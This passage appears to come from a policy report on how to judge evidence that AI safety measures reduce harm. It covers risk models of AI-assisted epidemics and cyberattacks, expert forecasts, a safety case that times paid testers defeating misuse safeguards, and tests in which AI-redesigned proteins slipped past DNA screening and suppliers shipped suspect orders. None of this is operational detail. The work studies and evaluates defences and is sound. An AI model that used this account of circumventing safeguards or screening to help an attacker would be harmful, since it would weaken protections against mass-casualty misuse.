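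The researchers then asked forecasters what they would believe if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Given this fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Forecasters evidently think that laboratory skill matters but that other barriers would still stop most attackers. Distinguishing a risk of 0.3 per cent from one of 0.7 per cent at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 750 years of waiting for epidemics, whereas a trial takes a few months. But the trial would measure only the uplift, and estimating the resulting outbreak risk would still require judgement.

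The respondents' estimates were closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that evidence builds consensus. That may be so, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and people often move towards a group's answers whether or not the group is right.

### Building a risk model step by step

A quantitative risk model splits the problem into parts that people can estimate and check separately. This can show which part two experts disagree about, which a forecast of the final risk doesn't reveal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes how to build such a model.

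The modellers first choose a scenario by specifying who attacks, what they attack and how. They then divide it into factors:

risk per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divide the chance of success further into the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Using more steps makes each one easier to estimate, but a long list may leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole.

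Next they estimate each factor as it would be without AI, using past cases and statistics where they exist, and a specialist reviews the numbers. To test one reviewer of a cyberattack model, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly changed three of its twelve probabilities and the reasons given for each. The reviewer objected to all three. This kind of check is useful and takes little effort, but the test involved only one person, in a field with many past attacks to learn from.

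The modellers then estimate how AI changes each factor. Because nobody can observe this directly, they tie the estimates to an indicator, usually a benchmark. They might ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if it had an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the modellers combine the revised estimates.

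Here is a simple version for the running example, with invented values:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 15 |
| Attacker obtains what is needed | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker completes the laboratory work | 2% | 4% |
| The attack starts an epidemic | 10% | 10% |
| Expected epidemics per year | 0.002 | 0.006 |

AI triples the risk here, partly by encouraging more people to try. If the outside-testing law led to safeguards that lowered the laboratory figure from 4 to 3 per cent, the model's estimate would fall by a quarter, to 0.0045 epidemics a year. An evaluator could use a randomised trial to estimate the change in the laboratory figure, but would need other evidence for the remaining rows.

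The last step is to calculate how uncertainty in the factors affects the result, using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

The answer depends heavily on whether errors in different factors are correlated. Suppose that each of the four factors in the column without AI has a 90 per cent range from a third of its estimate to three times its estimate, with uncertainty that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the total's 90 per cent range is about nine times in either direction, from roughly 0.0002 to 0.018 epidemics a year. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range is 81 times in either direction, from roughly 0.00002 to 0.16. The average also rises,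 from about 0.005 epidemics a year to 0.07, because the very high values pull it up. Two modellers with identical estimates for every factor could therefore report average risks that differ more than tenfold.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues deal with part of this problem by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so that an expert's general pessimism affects every value in that run. They do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they accept that easier attacks would probably attract more people.

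### What happened when researchers modelled cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the models gave higher expected losses with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

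Both people and the AI model made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so comparing them shows how well the model could replace people. The model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps accumulated when the researchers combined the factors, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. It is unclear which was closer to the truth. At least one human made an obvious mistake, apparently overlooking the baseline and giving a value with AI that was a third of the value without it.

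In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce risk, part of the reduction was probably an artefact of the method. The simulated experts sometimes said that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and removing a long tail of high values lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

These models can't yet show whether a safety policy works, because they assume that attackers can use the AI without restriction. Murray, Quarks and colleagues left out safeguards because determined attackers could get around them, and suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gains access. The models also leave out new defences, some of which might use AI. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and present them as a starting point for criticism.

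### From the effort of defeating a safeguard to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. It is the most direct published attempt to use a test of safeguards to estimate harm.

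The hypothetical developer hires skilled testers and pays them to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards. It records how much time each tester spends for each request that succeeds, and adds time for the accounts that a real user would have lost. The argument needs several other inputs:

- the number of attempts to cause the harm each year
- how long attackers are willing to keep trying
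- the damage from a successful attempt
- the chance of success after a given time without AI, and with the unprotected assistant
- how many requests an attacker would make per day

Experts estimate the first three and the chance of success without AI. They also estimate the chance of success with the unprotected assistant, using tests of what it can do to help.

The main idea is that safeguards delay an attacker. Someone who makes Q requests a day needs r ÷ Q days to make r of them with the unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same point later:

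p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success by that time. Some attackers will have given up by then. To obtain the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the times that attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success. The risk that the assistant adds is the result with the protected assistant minus the result without AI. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without AI uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, which appears to be a misprint.)

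In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year. They give up after three months in 80 per cent of the attempts and after twelve months in the rest. The safeguards double the time everything takes, so an attacker achieves as much in twelve months using the assistant with safeguards as in six months using it without them.

| Assistant | Chance of success within 3 months | Chance of success within 12 months | Expected successes per year |
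|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Unprotected | 0.1% | 1% | 0.028 |
| Protected | 0 | 0.3% | 0.006 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.026 successes a year. With them, it adds 0.004, so the safeguards remove about 85 per cent of the added risk. If the developer had set a limit of 0.005, the assistant with safeguards would meet it.

That conclusion depends on numbers that the testers never measured, so it can change even if the safeguards delay each attacker exactly as much as before. If 40 per cent of attackers persist for a year instead of 20 per cent, the protected assistant adds 0.008 successes and fails. It also fails if the assistant encourages more people to try. With twenty attempts instead of ten, it adds 0.010 successes. Clymer and colleagues assume the number of attempts is fixed, but in Righetti's model of epidemic risk AI doubles the share of people who try.

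The argument also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. It assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant has safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, and propose choosing values that make the risk look higher than it probably is. This is reasonable for a developer who must show that risk is below a limit. It is less suitable for estimating a law's effect, because overstating the risk both with and without the law can make the difference between them too large or too small.

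At several points where data are lacking, the safety case lists only "expert assessment" as evidence. These include whether the test requests represent what attackers would ask, and whether the simplifying assumptions and the experts' own estimates are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Its advantage over a conditional forecast is that one important input comes from a test that could produce an unfavorable result. If testers need half as much time next month, the estimated risk goes up, and the developer has to respond.

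The argument also depends on timing. The developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any problem within a month. In one simulation with example values, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after a method that defeats all the safeguards becomes widely available, so the developer has time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The argument doesn't work for harms that someone could cause within days, or for models whose weights people have already downloaded.

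### Errors that experts share

If all the experts are wrong in the same way, asking more of them doesn't help. Suppose that each expert's error has a correlation of ρ with every other expert's. A panel of n experts is then only as informative as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 46 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

There is evidence that forecasters share errors on questions that researchers have been able to check. Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. Forecasters underestimated AI on this test but overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory with its help, so no simple correction, such as doubling every estimate, would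 have fixed both errors.

Experts had said that the risk would be 1.5 per cent if AI passed the virology test. AI had already passed when the follow-up began, yet the median estimate there was 0.3 per cent. The two panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it suggests that once a condition is met, people may raise their estimates less than a conditional forecast implies, perhaps because they decide that the test was a poor guide to danger.

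Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti's model gives a risk of about 1 per cent a year with capable AI and no added safeguards, which is close to the experts' 1.25 and 1.5 per cent, and its reviewers' median estimates were similar. But Righetti is also an author of the 2025 expert study, and in the report on the model Righetti thanks that study's lead author, Bridget Williams, and the same institute for helping to run a forecasting survey. The two studies also share methods and much of their limited evidence.

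The best available check on experts' estimates is to ask each expert some questions that will soon have answers and see who does well. The 15 respondents who best predicted the laboratory trial, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, put outbreak risk at 0.18 per cent before the results and 0.10 per cent afterwards. Their estimates deserve somewhat more weight, but skill at predicting how students will perform in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting whether anyone will start an epidemic.

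### Scenarios nobody modelled

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), several of whom had built the models under discussion, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the weaknesses of these methods. They warn that a model covering only some of the ways a disaster could happen gives a lower bound on the total risk. The cyberattack models, for example, assign no probability to routes that the modellers didn't think of.

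Leaving scenarios out of a risk model can make a safety policy's estimated benefit too large. Suppose the modelled scenarios contribute 0.4 percentage points of yearly risk and the omitted ones contribute another 0.6. A law that halves the modelled risk and doesn't affect the rest reduces the total by 20 per cent, not 50. The reduction is smaller still if blocked attackers switch to a method the model omits.

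A risk model that leaves out some routes to harm may still rank policies correctly. If several models with different structures all find that DNA screening prevents more harm than outside testing, that ranking may be sound even if their estimates of total risk differ tenfold. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models for this reason, as climate scientists do. The models have to differ in substance, however, because their agreement is not evidence about a route that they all leave out.

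To check the model for missing routes, a separate team can list ways to cause the harm before it sees the model. If the list contains many routes that the model lacks, the modellers should add an allowance for unknown routes and report how the result changes as that allowance grows. Near misses can also reveal missing routes.

### Numbers that look more exact than they are

A result such as "0.4 per cent a year" can give readers more confidence than the evidence supports, and adding detail to a risk model can make this worse. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten has forty-five. Modellers can't safely ignore these possible correlations, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too.

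Estimates also depend on how a survey defines the harm and averages the answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with "pragmatic mitigations". At a constant rate, that is over 2 per cent a year, about five times the 0.4 per cent in the biosecurity study. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the larger survey also counted cyberattacks, financial losses above $100 billion and intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy, and it reported means instead of medians. If nine experts say 0.1 per cent and one says 10 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is 1.09 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what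 experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

The main argument for using numbers anyway is that other people can find the errors in them. Someone who writes that AI "significantly" increases risk can defend the claim whatever happens. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in losses from cyberattacks and losses stay flat, its makers have to re-examine it. This argument is convincing for common cybercrime but much less so for epidemics, because a decade without a major epidemic is compatible with almost every published estimate.

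Comparing risk with and without a policy avoids some of the uncertainty. In the earlier example, lowering the laboratory figure from 4 to 3 per cent reduces risk by a quarter whether there are fifteen attempts a year or fifteen hundred, because the number of attempts appears in both totals and cancels out. A factor cancels out only if the policy leaves it unchanged. An evaluator can therefore know the proportional effect of a safeguard better than the absolute risk, but a government still needs the absolute risk to decide whether a reduction of a quarter is worth its cost.

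Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs matter most to an estimate. The modeller changes one input at a time across its plausible range and records how much the estimate changes. In the safety-case example, doubling the share of persistent attackers was enough to reverse the conclusion, so a developer should report that result next to the main estimate and look for better evidence on persistence. If changing an input barely affects the estimate, further research on that input would waste money. Changing inputs one at a time can miss the combined effect of errors that occur together, so the modeller should also try several pessimistic values at once.

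No check of this kind can show that a model matches reality. Jackson and colleagues accept that a catastrophe model can't be tested against outcomes, and suggest testing its parts. Before researchers run a trial, the modellers should write down what their model predicts for the step the trial will measure. They should compare the prediction with the trial's result before adding that result to the model, because a model that already includes a result will always appear to agree with it.

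The workshop participants also wanted modellers to list every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. For the outside-testing law, one entry might be that about 5 per cent of novices can complete the core laboratory tasks with AI. The evidence would be the mid-2025 trial, and the entry would need review as soon as a much more capable model came out. Most participants preferred updating after such events to updating on fixed dates, because a yearly review could leave a government relying on an estimate for AI models that attackers had stopped using months earlier.

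## Combining the links and grading the whole claim

If researchers carried out every study described so far, they would have repeat tests and company records for the finding and fixing links, a randomised trial for the hindering link, and forecasts and risk models for the harm link. No formula combines these into a single degree of proof. An evaluator has to judge the evidence on each link by standards that suit that kind of evidence, then work out how far doubts about any one link weaken the claim that the outside-testing law prevents epidemics.

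### Judging the evidence on one link

Epidemiologists have long had to judge causes that they could not test in a trial, such as hazards at work. Hill, in *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture from 1965, listed nine things to consider before treating an association as cause and effect:

- how strong the association is
- whether different studies find it
- whether it is specific to one cause and one effect
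- whether the cause came first
- whether a larger dose has a larger effect
- whether there is a plausible mechanism
- whether it fits what else is known
- whether experiments support it
- whether similar causes have similar effects

For the fixing link, an evaluator could check whether fixes come after outside reports, whether developers fix reported flaws sooner than unreported ones of equal severity, and whether this happens at several companies. Of Hill's nine considerations, only the order of events must hold for every true causal claim. Plausibility and analogy deserve little weight, because almost every proposed policy comes with a plausible story and a comparison. Hill did not mean the list as a scorecard, so the number of considerations a claim meets should not be used as its grade.

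GRADE, a system that many health organisations use when they write guidelines, is more formal. Raters judge the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then lower the rating for flaws in the studies, conflicting results, imprecision, signs that unfavourable results went unpublished, and indirectness, which means that the people, treatment or outcome in the studies differ from those in the question. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the known biases would have made the effect look smaller.

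The same study can earn different ratings for different questions. As evidence on how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory, the trial of novices with and without AI starts at high. It loses one or two levels for imprecision because only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks. As evidence that safeguards prevent epidemics, the trial drops to very low because it is also indirect in three ways: the participants were not attackers, the tasks were harmless, and nobody compared a model with and without safeguards.

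GRADE is useful for rating the hindering link but less useful for rating the whole claim. Nearly all evidence about harms that have not yet been seen is indirect, so raters would put a carefully tested chain and an educated guess in the same lowest category. To tell the two apart, an evaluator also needs evidence about how the policy produces its effect.

### Evidence of how a policy works

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in medicine takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence can expose errors in the other. A difference between two groups may have some other cause, and a convincing mechanism may leave out a second path that works in the opposite direction, as happened with the heart drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

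Critics reply that a good trial can be enough without a known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. The critics have a good case when harms are frequent. If a randomised trial shows that phone calls from banks halve fraud losses, a government can rely on the result without knowing why customers listened. For epidemics there is no difference in outcomes to observe, so the argument has to rest mostly on evidence of mechanism, which the heart drugs show can be badly misleading.

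Political scientists call the detailed study of a mechanism in a single case **process tracing**. The researcher lists rival explanations and looks for evidence that would be much more likely under one than under another. Suppose a developer fixed a flaw after outside testers reported it, and an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the report caused the fix and that the developer would have fixed it anyway.

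| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the report caused the fix | Chance if it did not | Belief that the report caused the fix, if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first task record for the fix is later than the report | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| A manager's message moves staff to the flaw "because of the report" | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The task record is what researchers call a hoop test. Failing it seriously weakens an explanation, but passing it proves little. The message is a smoking gun, so finding it would be strong evidence. Its absence is only weak evidence against the explanation, because managers often give such instructions in person. An evaluator who looks only for smoking guns will miss many real effects, and relying only on hoop tests will lead them to credit the report with fixes that were already under way.

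We can't simply multiply these updates if the pieces of evidence share a source. For example, a second message from a manager who wants to please the regulator adds little evidence to the first.

### When a result holds somewhere else

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that a trial shows a policy worked in one place, and that using it elsewhere requires a separate argument. A cause usually produces its effect only together with other conditions, which Cartwright calls support factors. If these are missing in the new place, the policy may do nothing.

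Cartwright uses class size as an example. In Tennessee in the 1980s, a large randomised trial found that young children learned more in smaller classes. California then reduced class sizes statewide from 1996, with disappointing results. Schools had to hire many teachers at once, some without full qualifications, and held classes in rooms they had used for other purposes. The Tennessee result was sound, but it had depended on a supply of good teachers and suitable rooms.

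Suppose a trial of one AI model shows that a filter halves the share of novices who complete a stand-in for a harmful task, and a legislature then requires the same filter on all frontier models. In the trial, users could not remove the filter because the model ran on the developer's own servers, but they can remove it from a model with downloadable weights. Staff in the trial reviewed flagged conversations and closed accounts, whereas a small developer may have nobody to review the flags. The filter could also read everything the trial model wrote, but a more capable model may answer in ways that the filter was not built to recognise.

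If these conditions hold for models that account for 60 per cent of the misuse, and the filter has no effect on other models, the requirement reduces completed misuse by 30 per cent instead of 50. This assumes that nobody switches to the other models.

Requiring a safeguard everywhere also changes the conditions that determine how well it works. If every developer installs the same filter, one method of defeating it works on every model. But a misuser blocked by one model will have fewer unprotected models to switch to, so a universal rule could prevent more harm than the trial of a single model suggests. A bigger trial on the same model would not show which effect is larger. The evaluator has to list the support factors and check each one in the places where the rule would apply.

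### The four links with ranges

The earlier calculation for the outside-testing law multiplied one value for each link, giving an 8.4 per cent reduction in the epidemic risk from the covered models. The table below uses those as the middle values and adds a low and a high value for each link. All the values are invented except 0.14.

| Link | Low | Middle | High | Law's effect if only this link varies | Share of the total spread |
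|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.8% to 10.8% | 4% |
| Fixing | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4% to 13.4% | 19% |
| Hindering | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.1% to 12.6% | 20% |
| Harm | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7% to 12.6% | 57% |

The low value for fixing, 0.14, comes from the Belfer Center study of outside testing, in which companies had publicly documented a specific response to 25 of 179 significant findings. The true rate could be higher, because developers may fix some flaws silently, or lower, because some announced fixes may not work. The figure also doesn't measure the law's effect. It mostly describes what companies do without the law, because hardly any law required outside testing or a response to it at the time. The rate under the law could be lower than 0.14, for instance if the flaws found only because of a legal duty are also the hardest to fix.

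Four links with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, which are equally likely if the three values for each link are equally likely and the links are independent. Across these combinations, the share of the risk that the law removes ranges from 0.03 to 39 per cent. Leaving out the four lowest and four highest results keeps about 90 per cent of the combinations and narrows the range to 0.11 to 24 per cent. The median is 2.4 per cent, well below the single-value answer of 8.4 per cent, because most of the ranges extend further down than up in proportion to their middle values. In about a third of the combinations, the law removes less than 1 per cent of the risk.

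The last column of the table shows how much each link contributes to the variance of the result, measured on a logarithmic scale because the calculation multiplies the links together. The harm link accounts for more than half of the variance. The finding link accounts for almost none, although it is the easiest for inspectors and testers to study.

The most informative study would therefore measure how often people who lose help from one model succeed by another route. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use a covered model with or without its fixes, and let half of each group also use any other AI model. Suppose the fixes lower completion of a harmless stand-in task by 5 percentage points among people who can't switch models, and by 1 point among people who can. The harm value for this task is then 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

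If such a study narrowed the harm value to between 0.2 and 0.4, the highest possible effect of the law would be about 150 times the lowest, down from about 1,400 times. A study that narrowed the fixing value equally well, to between 0.3 and 0.6, would reduce the ratio only to about 490.

The switching study would be expensive. If completion fell from 10 to 5 per cent in one half and from 10 to 9 per cent in the other, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of the four groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. A computer-based task that more people can finish would require fewer participants but provide less direct evidence about laboratory work. Neither version could show whether fewer completed tasks would lead to fewer epidemics.

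The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the law backfires because blocked misusers switch to a tool that serves them better. All 81 combinations are above zero only because the table has no negative values.

### Five levels of proof

A range shows how large the effect might be, but officials also need to know what they can honestly say about a policy today. The following scale is one way to decide. A mechanism reaches a level only if the evidence also supports every level below it.

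| Level | Evidence needed | What a policymaker may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plausible argument | A complete causal chain in which no link is known to be false | "This could reduce the harm, and we know what would prove us wrong." |
| 2. Proven implementation | Records or tests from someone other than the firms concerned | "Firms are carrying out the measure." |
| 3. Proven change in developer conduct | A comparison with what firms would have done anyway, or process tracing of a fair sample of cases | "Firms act differently because of the measure." |
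| 4. Proven reduction in danger | A controlled comparison with and without the measure, on a task shown to resemble the harmful one | "The measure makes the harmful act harder." |
| 5. Proven or well-bounded reduction in harm | For frequent harms, a count set against an estimate of the counterfactual. For severe harm, a tested range for every link, including switching and backfiring | "The measure reduces the harm by between this much and that much." |

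The range from 0.11 to 24 per cent would not be enough to put the outside-testing law at level 5, because most of the values behind it are guesses and nobody has tested whether the harm value can fall below zero. A range is well bounded when studies, rather than the evaluator's choice of inputs, rule out the values outside it.

### What tests of DNA screening have found

Screening of synthetic DNA orders needs its own evidence before it can be graded. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Screening can prevent an epidemic only if the software flags the dangerous order, the supplier investigates and refuses it, and the buyer has no other way to get the material. Most published tests cover only the software.

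Screening software does well on clear-cut cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a blinded test by NIST, the US standards institute, in which six screening tools classified 999 sequences, about half of them dangerous. Every tool caught at least 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, and a majority vote of the six classified all 999 correctly. NIST chose unambiguous sequences to establish a baseline, so the result can't be extended to harder ones. Four of the tools' developers ran the test on their own products, but they did not have the answers, which makes this less of a concern. Most disagreements between a tool and NIST came from unsettled questions of definition, such as whether a gene that a microbe needs for ordinary metabolism counts as dangerous.

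AI design software has created harder cases. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) tested screening tools on AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, and the tools missed thousands of them. The developers then updated their tools, and detection improved to 97 per cent, according to Khan and Thorat's *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026).

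In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four of the updated tools could also recognise short pieces of such sequences. Two did so robustly without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers conclude that updated tools are effective against widely used design software, though they expect tools of this kind to become less effective as that software improves. However, they selected only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged at full length, so the study shows how well detection holds up for shorter pieces but provides little evidence about sequences that the tools had missed to begin with.

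Evidence about the suppliers is much less reassuring. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) reports a test with real orders in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that should have prompted questions. The test could not establish how many suppliers failed to notice and how many noticed but shipped because the sale was legal. Khan and Thorat report that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, responded that the system had worked as intended. Both accounts may be accurate, since suppliers can follow the system's rules and still ship to a dangerous customer. The test is also old, as an account carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center dates the screening practices involved to October 2023, before the current American rules.

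A better test would cover the whole process. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project in which a test team submits both sequences and customer profiles through suppliers' normal order systems. If the team also recorded what each supplier did after an alert, it could distinguish the failures that Edison and colleagues could not tell apart.

It is also unclear how many suppliers screen at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. A count of suppliers also gives a tiny firm the same weight as a market leader.

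The share of suppliers that screen orders matters because a refused buyer can try another supplier. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) presents a model in which screening achieves almost nothing when few suppliers take part and improves rapidly once 50 to 60 per cent do. Its summary gives roughly 80 per cent as the level needed for a meaningful reduction in risk, but a footnote describes that figure as a target rather than a threshold. The model is available only on request.

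A simplified version gives some idea of what drives the result. Suppose that an attacker picks suppliers at random, that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders where it exists, and that half of all caught attackers are stopped for good while the rest try again. If c is the share of suppliers that screen, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

(1 − 0.9c) ÷ (1 − 0.45c)

Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent lowers this chance from 95 to 90 per cent, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent lowers it from 44 to 32 per cent. Additional coverage becomes more valuable as coverage grows, as IFP claims, but its value does not jump at 50 or 60 per cent. Any such jump has to come from other assumptions, such as how many attackers are deterred by the risk of being caught. Outsiders would most need to see the numbers used for those assumptions.

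A new American policy may produce better evidence. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, and that NIST will verify the screening tools and test the suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, who include most of the people it would be useful to stop.

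Even if screening worked perfectly, the link from screening to reduced harm would still need evidence. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted on the new policy in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, considers screening necessary but points out that other routes to dangerous pathogens remain. The best-known forecast, from the Forecasting Research Institute, can't show how much those routes matter, because the study covered DNA screening only as part of a package with AI safeguards.

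### Grading three mechanisms

| Mechanism | Level | What supports it | What keeps it from the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of frontier models | 2 | Hundreds of published evaluations show that testing takes place | Few documented responses, and no estimate of what developers would have fixed anyway |
| Misuse safeguards | 3 | Developers added safeguards to new models when tests could not rule out dangerous help | No published trial compares novices with and without a safeguard on a task that resembles making a biological weapon |
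| Screening of DNA orders | 2 | Some suppliers screen, and independent test data show that the software works on clear cases | No public measure of how far any rule has changed what suppliers do |

These grades apply to the risk of epidemics, and the same mechanism can deserve a different grade for another harm. For persuasion, the conspiracy-theory experiments with GPT-4o come close to level 4, and fall short mainly because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the different versions of the model.

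DNA screening has one promising piece of evidence at level 3. IFP reports a conversation with a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American research grants. This is nearly conclusive evidence for that supplier, since the explanation is specific and the company had no obvious reason to invent it. But one case can't show how often the same thing happened elsewhere.

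A grade reflects how much is known about a mechanism, not how much good it does. DNA screening may well prevent more harm than misuse safeguards despite its lower grade. IFP argues that almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen depends on synthetic DNA. If so, the harm value for screening could be much higher than for a safeguard on one AI model, because a misuser can switch to another model.

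### How to recognise a bad synthesis

A sound review lists each study next to the link it tests and shows a blank for any link without studies. A common mistake is to count studies without asking which link they test. For example, a reviewer of DNA screening could find three encouraging studies of software and one discouraging study of suppliers, and conclude that the evidence is mostly favourable. But the software studies can't offset the supplier study, because even a perfect tool doesn't help if the supplier ignores its alerts. The count also exaggerates how much independent evidence there is, because some studies share researchers. The 2026 study of short pieces had thirteen authors, eight of whom had also worked on the NIST comparison.

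Other reviewers treat missing evidence as evidence of no effect. No response is documented for 86 per cent of significant AI safety findings, and after two or three retellings this can easily become "companies ignore 86 per cent of findings". Similarly, suppliers without publicly identifiable screening can be reported as doing no screening. A careful reviewer writes "unknown" in such cases and gives the range that the data allow, even if it runs from almost nothing to almost everything.

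Unpublished data from interested parties are harder to deal with, because secrecy is sometimes justified. Wittmann and colleagues withhold data that could help people evade screening, though other researchers can apply for access through an independent body. IFP supports its claim that screening across the industry is inadequate with several unpublished studies, and gives security as a reason for not publishing them. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, and they took part in one of the studies. They may be right, and the published test of suppliers points the same way. But a reader can't check whether the unpublished studies were well designed or whether less alarming ones exist. Khan and Thorat note that the results of suppliers' own internal tests are also unknown, and suppliers have an interest in screening looking adequate.

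Official-looking numbers can have the same weakness. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent. Nobody has measured that, so the ratio can't be more certain than the guess it relies on.

To find out how much a synthesis depends on unpublished sources, a reviewer can remove them and grade the mechanism again. Without the unpublished studies and the unpublished model, DNA screening stays at level 2, but the claim that it achieves almost nothing until half of all suppliers take part has no support left.

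## Deciding how much evidence to require, and writing rules that produce it

Misuse safeguards, outside testing and DNA screening all fall short of level 4 for epidemics, so a legislature that wants proof before it acts will have to wait, perhaps for years. The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is about whether it should. People on both sides often confuse the demand for evidence that a harm is likely with the demand for evidence that a particular measure would reduce it. A government can have plenty of evidence that a harm is likely without any evidence that its chosen measure would help.

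### The case for waiting

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. It would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Critics also objected to its new liability for harms and its requirement that cloud computing companies check who their customers are (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

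In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act. Wiener replied in a California Senate press release that voluntary commitments are unenforceable, and rejected any suggestion that the bill had no basis in evidence.

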